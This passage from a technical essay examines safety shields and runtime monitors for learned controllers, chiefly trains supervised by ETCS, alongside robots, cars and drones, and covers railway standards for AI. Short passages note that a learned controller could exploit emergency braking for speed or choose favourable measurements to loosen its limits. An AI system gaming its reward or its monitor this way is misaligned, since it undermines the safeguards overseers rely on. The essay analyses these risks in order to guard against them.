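The limit tightens gradually, whereas a Simplex switch does not intervene until the last safe moment and then takes over completely. A larger α allows later and more abrupt braking. The shield typically uses the permitted command closest to the one the controller proposed.

Finding a suitable function is difficult. If the brakes can deliver only 0.6 m/s², the function in the example is invalid, because at the edge it requires stronger braking than that. The condition also assumes continuous control, so a computer that acts at intervals needs an extra margin.

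*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails* draws on such methods for ways to constrain foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. A conversation has no obvious equivalent of speed and distance, so the safety margin is much harder to define for a chatbot than for a train.

### A train that learns its own limits

A shield based on a cautious model is also cautious. For example, if the train might be on a steep descent, the shield has to assume that it is. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents shields that relax a proved limit as the train takes measurements.

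They started from the rule that Platzer and Quesel had verified, which lets a train accelerate only if it could still stop in time afterwards. In their first adaptive version, the actual acceleration differs from the commanded acceleration u. It equals θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. A low θ could represent weak brakes, and a positive φ could represent a steady downhill pull. If B is the strongest braking command, the shield can count on a deceleration of

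θ_min × B − φ_max

where θ_min is the lowest value that θ could have and φ_max the highest value that φ could have. Suppose B is 1 m/s², θ is at least 0.7 and φ is at most 0.1. The guaranteed deceleration is 0.6 m/s², and the braking distance from 160 km/h is 1,646 metres. If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ at most 0.05, the distance falls to 1,162 metres. The proof covers all permitted values of the bounds, so nobody has to redo it when they change.

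A second version handles slopes that vary along the track. It requires advance knowledge of the strongest possible effect of a slope and how much that effect can change per metre. A measurement at one place then limits what the slope can be nearby. Averaging several measurements reduces the noise, but the older ones come from further back and are less informative about the slope under the train.

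#### The safety budget

Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has some chance of being wrong. The operator sets a safety budget, the total probability of failure it accepts. Each statistical estimate uses part of it. Once the budget runs out, the shield stops making new estimates but continues to protect the train.

The learned controller may help decide when to use the budget, but it can't see the measured values while doing so. The shield also never uses the same measurement in two steps. Without these restrictions, the controller could select measurements that are favorable by chance and make the slope look gentler than it is.

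If the model is correct, the probability that the train ever breaks the limit is no greater than the budget.

#### Results on simulated hills

In the simulations, a train started 1,000 metres from a station at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and had to stop within the last 100 metres. Every second, it either accelerated or braked at 4 m/s², far more than a main-line train can manage. Feng and colleagues compared controllers with no shield, a fixed shield and an adaptive shield. The figures are averages over three training runs, and a crash means the train overshot the station.

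| Track | Shield | Score after training | Crashes in training | Crashes in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hill every time | None | 8.3 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| | Fixed | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| | Adaptive | 7.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changing slopes, precise sensor | None | 10.0 | 102.7 | 0 |
| | Fixed | 5.8 | 0 | 0 |
| | Adaptive | 9.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Changing but smoother slopes, noisy sensor | None | 9.5 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
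| | Fixed | 5.8 | 0 | 0 |
| | Adaptive | 9.1 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed shield scored poorly because it had to assume the worst slope everywhere. In the first test, that slope could cancel 3 of the 4 m/s² of braking, so the shield allowed 450 metres for stopping from full speed. On level track, 113 metres would have been enough. The adaptive shield recovered about half to nine tenths of the lost score. In the tests with changing slopes, the score also included a small bonus for not using up the safety budget, so it doesn't measure travel time alone.

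Zero crashes is expected here, since the budget on the changing slopes was only 10⁻⁷ per journey. A further test with the noisy sensor shows the budget's effect more clearly. Training took at least 4,000 journeys, so a budget of 0.1 per journey allowed at least 400 crashes. With that budget, the shielded train crashed 124 times on average during training. With a budget of 0.001 it crashed 0.3 times on average, and with 10⁻⁵ it never crashed.

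The guarantee depends on assumptions about the train and its sensors. The shield needs the train's exact position and speed, and the measurement noise has to follow a known distribution. The first model also treats the braking response as constant. A train that learned its braking response on dry rails would keep using the same bound on a slippery stretch, where it would be too optimistic, so a shield for real trains would need a model that includes sudden loss of grip.

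The shield added at most 15 per cent to the training time. Across the paper's four case studies, which also cover a robot and an aircraft, software could prove 27 of the 32 required statements with little or no human help.

### Deriving the safe region automatically

Feng and colleagues had to write down the safe limit before they could prove it. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that derives the limit from a description of the system.

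The description is a game between the controller and its environment, which the controller wins if it can meet its goal whatever the environment does. The program works backwards from the goal to calculate, for each decision, the states from which the controller can still win. For decisions that repeat, it guesses a condition that should hold in every round and then checks it, so a bad guess wastes time but doesn't produce an unsafe answer. The result is a control envelope, a formula that describes a family of safe decisions instead of a single way to drive.

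One example is a simplified ETCS train, which can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B and must stay short of the end of its movement authority. The controller can act at any moment, so the program has to compute when the train must brake. The model also requires time to pass in every round. Otherwise, the controller could "win" by making endless decisions in a single instant, without the train ever moving.

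The program took 23 seconds on a laptop. For a train moving forwards at speed v, with a distance d left, the derived region simplifies to

d > v²/2B

which is the basic stopping condition without any delay. The paper's own simplified version has a plus sign that would make even a train too close to stop count as safe. This appears to be a misprint, because the full formula gives the condition above.

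The model assumes that the controller reacts instantly, the track is level, braking is constant and measurements are exact. It has no rule that keeps a stopped train at rest, so a train that continues "braking" starts to roll backwards, and the program classifies this as safe. Deriving the limit automatically saves engineers from working it out themselves, but they still have to check that the model describes their railway.

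The formula holds for any values of A and B, so engineers can reuse it for different trains. Two earlier tools, CESAR and NYCS, could not solve this example. On an older version of the example, in which the controller checks the train at regular intervals, the new program took 12 seconds and CESAR took 15. But NYCS solved all 25 problems about steering a drone around obstacles, while the new program solved only 17 and ran out of time on the rest. Kabra and colleagues tested only the derivation of envelopes and did not run a learned controller inside one.

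### When the safety rule changes during operation

Computing a shield can take minutes, which is a problem if the rule changes while the system is moving, such as when a train receives a new speed restriction or a robot discovers a new obstacle. Preparing shields in advance for every possible combination of rules is rarely practical. Corsi and colleagues studied a robot whose surroundings they divided into 400 grid cells, any of which could contain an obstacle, giving 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations.

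Their solution is to compute one shield per cell in advance and combine the relevant ones during operation. The combined shield first allows only the actions that all of these shields allow. This can leave the robot with no allowed action, for example when one obstacle forces it to turn left and another forces it to turn right. The algorithm therefore removes states with no allowed action, then any states from which the robot could not avoid them, and so on.

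The robot's sensors cover only a small square around it, so the shield treats everything beyond the square as unsafe. After each move, the shield is recomputed for the new surroundings, but the new version replaces the old one only if it can keep the robot safe from its current position. The method works only if the obstacles don't move.

Preparing the shields took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. Combining them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch. The simulated robot acts every 0.1 seconds, so an update lasting several seconds would be too slow for real-time use. The robot also got stuck in some simulations, because the shield guarantees that a safe action exists but not that the robot will make progress.

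### When the danger is a missed signal

The shields for trains and robots described so far receive reliable information about the state of the system, which a train that reads lineside signals with a camera may not have. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) tested what a shield can do when the perception itself is learned, in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*.

Researchers simulated a train driving through a small shunting yard. They trained a YOLOv8 image-recognition network to detect stop and permission signals, and ran it on real images. At each step, the simulation picked a random image that matched the train's position and the state of the signals. It then had a 25 per cent chance of changing something in the yard, such as a signal, and otherwise moved the train forward.

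The researchers tried two safeguards, a shield and a certificate checker. The shield used a map of the signals. It ignored any detection where the map had no signal, and it stopped the train in front of any mapped signal that the network failed to detect. The certificate checker used conventional image processing to look for the expected features of a signal in the part of the image that the network had marked, and rejected any detection it could not confirm.

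The researchers ran 500 simulations for each combination. A run ended when a dangerous situation arose or the train could go no further. Distances are in the simulation's own units.

| Map-based shield | Certificate checker | Average distance | Runs without a dangerous situation | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 6.4 | 100% | 500 |
| No | All except stop signals | 6.1 | 100% | 500 |
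| No | All signals | 221.2 | 63.2% | 0 |
| Yes | No | 247.8 | 82.8% | 20,611 |
| Yes | All except stop signals | 247.0 | 80.4% | 20,993 |
| Yes | All signals | 216.8 | 63.0% | 0 |

In the two configurations with a perfect safety record, the train hardly moved, because the network soon reported a stop signal that wasn't there and the train stopped permanently. The network also made thousands of false detections with the shield, but the shield ignored those that did not match the map, so the train could continue.

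The map helped less with missed signals, because it recorded where the signals were but not what they showed. Suppose the network correctly detects a permission signal and the shield lets the train proceed, but the signal changes to stop before the train reaches it and the network misses the change. Because the network has already found a signal at the expected place, the shield no longer intervenes, and the train can run past the stop signal.

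Adding the checker made this worse. It eliminated false detections but also rejected many correct ones, including stop signals. Rejecting a stop signal has the same effect as missing it, so the train was more likely to keep going after a signal changed to stop. The share of safe runs fell from 82.8 per cent with the shield alone to 63.0 per cent with both safeguards, far more than chance would explain in 500 runs. When the researchers exempted stop signals from the checker, the share rose to 80.4 per cent, not significantly different from the result with the shield alone.

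These percentages are not accident rates for a real railway, because the network made many mistakes, signals changed often, and the images were separate samples instead of a continuous view from a moving train. But the same problem could arise with a better network. Rejecting a doubtful detection is safe only if the train then stops, and here it could continue on an earlier permission. Gruteser and colleagues concluded that the shield needs better protection against missed signals. One option is to require the network to keep confirming the permission until the train reaches the signal. The train would then stop whenever the network stopped detecting the signal, which would cause more unnecessary stops.

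## How does ETCS protection compare with a shield, and could it supervise a learned driver?

ETCS does for a train roughly what a shield does for a learned controller. It could also supervise a learned ATO, because its guarantee against overspeed and overrun doesn't depend on how the ATO chooses its commands. But the guarantee relies on help from the railway that few other vehicles get, and it covers only some of the errors a learned driver could make.

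| | ETCS | Shields for learned controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rule | Speed limits and the end of the movement authority | Any rule that engineers can state formally |
| Model of motion | Braking along a track, with fixed margins | Anything from a train to an aircraft, sometimes refined by measurements |
| Knowledge of the world | Trackside signalling, plus speed and position sensors | Usually the vehicle's own sensors, or a simulator that supplies the exact state |
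| What it checks | The train's speed and position | Usually each command before it takes effect |
| Fallback | Braking, if necessary to a standstill | A verified controller or the nearest permitted command |
| Freedom left to the driver | Any command until the train reaches a limit | Varies, up to the most that the model permits |
| Integrity of the computer | SIL 4 | Usually research software without a safety level |
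| Independence | Separate from the ATO, but supplies its position and braking data | Separate logic, often using the same data as the controller |
| Evidence for approval | Certified development, failure analysis and years of service | Proofs about a model, and simulations |

Because ETCS checks only the train's state, its margins have to cover the worst command the ATO could have given. A shield that checks commands in advance can correct them in steps. Under the rule in Feng and colleagues' train model, with one second between checks and a guaranteed deceleration of 0.7 m/s², a train at 160 km/h needs at least 1,488 metres left to accelerate at 0.5 m/s² and at least 1,455 metres to hold its speed, and it has to brake fully at 1,411 metres. The train passes from the first limit to the last in less than two seconds, so a filter meant to make the ride smoother would have to start earlier.

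Feng and colleagues' shield can also relax its limits as it measures the train's real braking, while ETCS keeps the same stored values all day. ETCS could not easily adjust its values this way. Its default confidence level allows one emergency stop in a billion to fall short of the assumed braking on dry rails, and a railway would need about 3 billion stops without a shortfall to confirm that. The adaptive shield needs far fewer measurements because it assumes that their errors follow a normal distribution. If it accepted a 10⁻⁷ probability that the error in one measurement would exceed its margin, that margin would be about 5.2 standard deviations. The guarantee then depends on the normal distribution holding for errors far larger than engineers usually see in tests.

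A proof covers every sequence of commands in the model, which no amount of time in service can do. But it assumes that the computer, the wiring and the brake connection work correctly, and certification covers those.

### Why a railway is a favourable case

A train moves along a single line, so a shield can represent its motion with two numbers, position and speed. Dividing each into 100 steps gives 10,000 combinations to check. A car needs at least four numbers (two position coordinates, heading and speed), which gives 100 million combinations. Adding a second car brings the total to 10¹⁶.

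The trackside equipment also sends the train a limit on how far it may go. The interlocking and the radio block centre have already determined whether another train is ahead, so ETCS doesn't have to work this out from a camera image. Much of the difficulty in shielding a robot comes from having to determine on board what is ahead.

Finally, a train can usually stop safely, partly because the railway ends the next train's movement authority behind the stopped train. Without this protection, the following train could hit it, and braking would be a much poorer fallback.

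#### A fire in a tunnel

That last advantage is lost when a train catches fire in a tunnel. A burning train halfway through a 5-kilometre tunnel reaches the open in under two minutes at 80 km/h. If it stops there instead, its passengers may have to walk up to 2.5 kilometres through smoke.

ETCS may cause such a stop while working as designed. The movement authority could end inside the tunnel, or the ATO could drive too close to the limit and trigger the emergency brake. A fault in ETCS can have the same effect, since the equipment normally applies the brakes when it fails.

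In shielding terms, the safe set now has to exclude positions from which the train can't leave the tunnel, so the protection has to act before the train enters. A railway could hold each train outside until its movement authority extends past the far end, but at 80 km/h that would keep trains at least 3 minutes 45 seconds apart, and a line with a train every three minutes would lose capacity. The railway would also still need to prevent unnecessary braking inside the tunnel, because ETCS does not prevent it.

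### What changes on the road and in the air

A road vehicle has to find its own limits. So did Corsi and colleagues' robot, whose shield treats everything outside its field of view as unsafe. Suppose a car follows the same rule on a bend with 60 metres of visible road, takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². It can stop short of a fixed obstacle from about 92 km/h. If another car could come round the bend at the same speed, and both brake in the same way, the limit falls to about 62 km/h. If the other driver doesn't brake, the car could be hit even when stationary, so no speed limit can rule out a collision.

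The robot's obstacles never moved, so its shield needed no assumptions about how others would move. A shield for traffic must assume something about how other people drive. Assuming they may drive badly leaves the car unable to join a busy road, while assuming they drive well means the guarantee holds only if they do. ETCS avoids this trade-off because the signalling controls where other trains may go.

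*Certified Control*, a 2021 article by Daniel Jackson and colleagues, proposes that learned software in road vehicles produce results that a separate safety controller can verify from the same inputs. CLEARSY (2026) recommends this approach to railway engineers. Only the safety controller needs a SIL, and the approach works if a simple check can recognise a correct result. In the shunting-yard simulations of Gruteser and colleagues, a checker of this kind rejected many correct detections, including detections of stop signals.

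In aviation, the standard practice ASTM F3269 describes runtime assurance similar to the Simplex architecture, with a recovery function as the simple controller.

An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so the recovery function has to keep it flying until it can land. The safe set therefore also depends on fuel or battery charge, wind and the distance to a landing place. A drone that flies at 20 m/s and has five minutes of charge left can reach a landing site 6 kilometres away in still air, but only 3 kilometres away against a headwind of 10 m/s. A change in the wind can take the drone out of its safe set even if the controller makes no error.

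Aircraft share some of the railway's other advantages. Air traffic control keeps many aircraft apart, and an operator can reserve a block of airspace for a drone. A monitor then has a boundary to enforce, as ETCS does, but it still needs a trustworthy measurement of the aircraft's position.

### Learned train controllers in 2025 and 2026

Conventional ATO uses little machine learning. In *Driving the future of autonomous train operation*, Idrovo, Zabalegui and colleagues (2025) name the PID controller as the most widely used method of speed control and list reinforcement learning as future work. A PID controller responds to the current speed error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. A GoA2 simulator presented by Europe's Rail is also conventional. It picks an energy-saving speed profile from a precomputed set and follows it with a controller that predicts the train's motion.

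Researchers have nevertheless trained many train controllers. *Review on Electric Railway System Optimization* (2026) lists three reinforcement-learning methods for train control, one for high-speed trains and two for urban railways. Their aims include keeping trains punctual, saving energy and coping with disturbances.

A system by Mingyu Lyu and Masafumi Miyatake most closely resembles the division between ATO and ETCS. According to Sophia University's *Researchers develop a new reinforcement learning framework* (2026), their network retains information about earlier states of the train, so it can account for delays in traction and braking. It first learned from examples of expert driving and then by trial and error. A safety filter overrides commands that would break a speed limit or leave too little room to brake.

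The researchers tested the filtered learner in simulated runs of about 2 kilometres between stations, with slopes, changing speed limits and required arrival times. It learned faster and performed better than four common reinforcement-learning methods. Its energy use was comparable to the theoretical minimum, which a slower planning method can find under ideal conditions. The university's account of the simulations does not mention ETCS braking curves, position error or AD mode. The results therefore show that a filtered learner can drive a simulated urban train well, but not how often ETCS would intervene on a main line.

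In *Practical Intelligent Automatic Train Operations which Optimize Switching Times Autonomously*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that they successfully applied their method, Meta-ATO, to Xi'an Metro Line 9. The method builds a detailed simulator from relatively little data and uses reinforcement learning to decide when to switch between driving phases. They report good comfort, precise stopping and low energy use. They do not say in their summary whether passenger trains ran under the system, and they do not mention ETCS.

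Meta-ATO can also adjust its own strategy, so experts no longer have to retune it periodically. That would help with worn brakes or new rolling stock, but the software in service would no longer be the version that engineers tested. *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* (Braband and Schäbe, 2022) covers only systems that stay unchanged after training, because proving the safety of self-learning systems is far more complicated. ETCS would still enforce its limits after every update, but a test of the ATO's door requests or braking forces would apply only to the version tested.

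A learner could also change the timetable after disruptions such as strong winds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Integration of Train Trajectory Optimization and Timetable Rescheduling* combines this task with driving. ETCS and the interlocking would still keep the trains apart, but one poor decision could delay many trains.

*How to ensure a safe control strategy?* (Zhao, 2023) had already proposed a shield around such a controller for urban trains, because reinforcement learning can't guarantee safe commands during or after training. A scheme presented at RSSRail (2022), a conference on railway safety, includes a level at which an adaptive ATO runs under conventional ATP and optimises energy, capacity or comfort. None of these works demonstrates a learned ATO under real ETCS equipment.

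### What the software standards allow

CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the software standard known as EN 50716, rates techniques for each integrity level. Its predecessor, EN 50128, gave AI the same ratings but covered only AI used to correct faults. The general functional safety standard, IEC 61508, is slightly more lenient at SIL 1, according to Milburn and Erskine (2019).

| Standard | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 | SIL 2 to 4 |
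|---|---|---|---|
| EN 50716 | No recommendation for or against | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| EN 50128 | No recommendation for or against | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| IEC 61508 | No such level | No recommendation for or against | Not recommended |

"Not recommended" is not a ban. A supplier that uses such a technique has to record its reasons in the software quality plan, and an assessor may then accept or reject them. CENELEC lists four problems that make this hard:

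- The training data have to cover enough of the situations that occur in practice.
- Engineers can't analyse the structure of the trained software, so they don't know how much of it their tests cover.
- They have to check that the software has learned the right function and not merely an approximation that fits the examples.
- Tiny changes to an input can completely change the result, because the software relies on statistical correlations instead of causes.

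A learned driving function at GoA2 therefore faces no objection in principle, if it belongs at Basic Integrity. It still needs the usual documents and tests for that level, such as a requirements specification and a validation report, as well as software version control. CENELEC treats the program that runs the training as ordinary software.

At GoA3 and GoA4, by contrast, Foreste and colleagues found that half of the driving functions need a SIL. For those, a supplier would have to justify a technique that the standard advises against, or add barriers that bring the functions down to Basic Integrity. Using a neural network doesn't change the required SIL because, as Braband and Schäbe point out, a function's SIL depends on the consequences of its failure, whatever technology implements it.

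Present-day AI is also poorly suited to numerical failure targets. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by engineers at Alstom, notes that the target accuracy for AI models is typically 80 to 99 per cent. At 99 per cent, a model that makes one decision per second is wrong 36 times an hour. Few of those errors would be dangerous, but SIL 4 requires a rate below one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

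The standards are changing slowly. In April 2026 CENELEC circulated a draft amendment, also titled *Railway Applications*, that gives guidance on AI and machine learning, including generative AI, but adds no new technical requirements. According to BSI, the working group also wants to acknowledge AI's potential in non-safety-critical areas and give examples.

EN 50716 includes a technique much like a shield, called a safety bag. This is an external monitor on an independent computer, built to a different specification, that ensures the main computer's actions are "safe, not necessarily correct". The standard recommends it for SIL 1 to 4. This recommendation supports the principle behind supervising a learned ATO, but it does not change the standard's rating for AI.

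### What ETCS would contain

| Error by a learned ATO | Would ETCS contain it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps power on before a lower speed limit | Yes, if its data and the brakes are sound | A filter that corrects the command earlier |
| Brakes too late for a stop | Yes, with the emergency brake, if there is enough grip | The same filter |
| Requests door opening in the wrong place | No | Conventional software for the doors |
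| Drives with excessive force or jerks | No | Fixed limits in the TCMS |
| Uses up the air in a freight train's brakes | No, and the emergency brake becomes weaker | Pressure monitoring that stops the pattern |
| Provokes emergency braking again and again | No, because each stop is ETCS working as designed | A lockout after repeated interventions |

ETCS responds to the first two errors in the same way whether the ATO made them because of a programming mistake, a situation missing from the training data or a manipulated input.

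Designers can avoid some of the other errors by using learning for fewer functions. ERA's specification already separates planning the speed profile from stopping at platforms and commanding the motors. If only the planning function is learned, and conventional software keeps the planned profile below the ETCS limits, most mistakes would only make the train late or waste energy. This design would keep much of the energy saving without having a neural network request door operation or control brake force.

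#### Why repeated emergency braking needs attention

Reinforcement learning can produce a driver that runs faster at the expense of occasional emergency stops. Suppose driving close to the ETCS limit saves six seconds per approach, the upper end of what AD mode could gain. If training counts an emergency stop as a loss of 10 minutes, driving this way is still a net gain as long as fewer than one approach in 100 ends in an emergency stop. Lowering that threshold to one in 100,000 would require a penalty equal to almost seven days of delay. Training would also need a great many simulated approaches to estimate how often such a rare event happens.

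The risk of an overrun depends on when emergency stops happen as well as how many there are. The earlier estimate of 10⁻⁷ overruns per hour assumed that emergency stops were unrelated to slippery rails, so that only one stop in 10,000 happened on them. But a learned ATO trained mostly on dry rails might misjudge its braking when the rails are slippery. If one in 100 of its emergency stops happened on slippery rails, the rate would be 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times higher, without any fault in ETCS. Conventional software can make the same mistake, but a neural network's response to conditions outside its training is harder to predict. Every train in the fleet may also run the same network, so many could misjudge their braking at the same time.

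A fixed braking margin, a lower cap on braking effort in poor conditions and a record of ETCS interventions would reduce this risk. Engineers could require them without knowing how the network works. They would also need to test the ATO with an accurate model of ETCS and of poor adhesion. The published accounts of the learned controllers do not describe such tests.

### Does the railway precedent carry over?

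Software without a safety level already drives main-line trains under ETCS, which gives supporters of shielding a working example. The argument for the bound on overspeed doesn't depend on a person having written the driving rules, so if it holds for conventional software, it also holds for a neural network that can't interfere with ETCS.

The best reply is that the arrangement is acceptable partly because of safeguards outside ETCS. A driver watches the track, interlocks guard the doors, and engineers can read and test a conventional ATO to find errors that ETCS does not detect. The service record also comes overwhelmingly from drivers who try to stay within the limits, so it is good evidence that the equipment works but weaker evidence about a controller that keeps testing those limits and relies on the brakes and rails each time. ETCS would still bound overspeed, but a learned ATO needs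 its own evidence for everything else.

Those who doubt that the precedent transfers can argue that railways had solved the hard problems long before anyone added a shield. They had fenced the line, fixed the route, tracked every train and built equipment to calculate how far each may go. A car in a city has none of this, and for many tasks nobody can write the safety rule as a limit on measurable quantities. A shield would then depend on the accuracy of its perception system, which may itself be learned.

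The reply is to choose or create places that resemble a railway, such as a fenced industrial site, a reserved lane or a closed block of airspace. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may work. The Alstom engineers give the example of a weld-inspection system whose domain limits the image brightness, the camera angle and how far the part may shift. A vehicle could have a domain too, with a second monitor to check whether conditions are still within it. But the vehicle then needs a safe response when fog or an unexpected road user takes it outside that domain, and stopping may not be safe in traffic or in the air.
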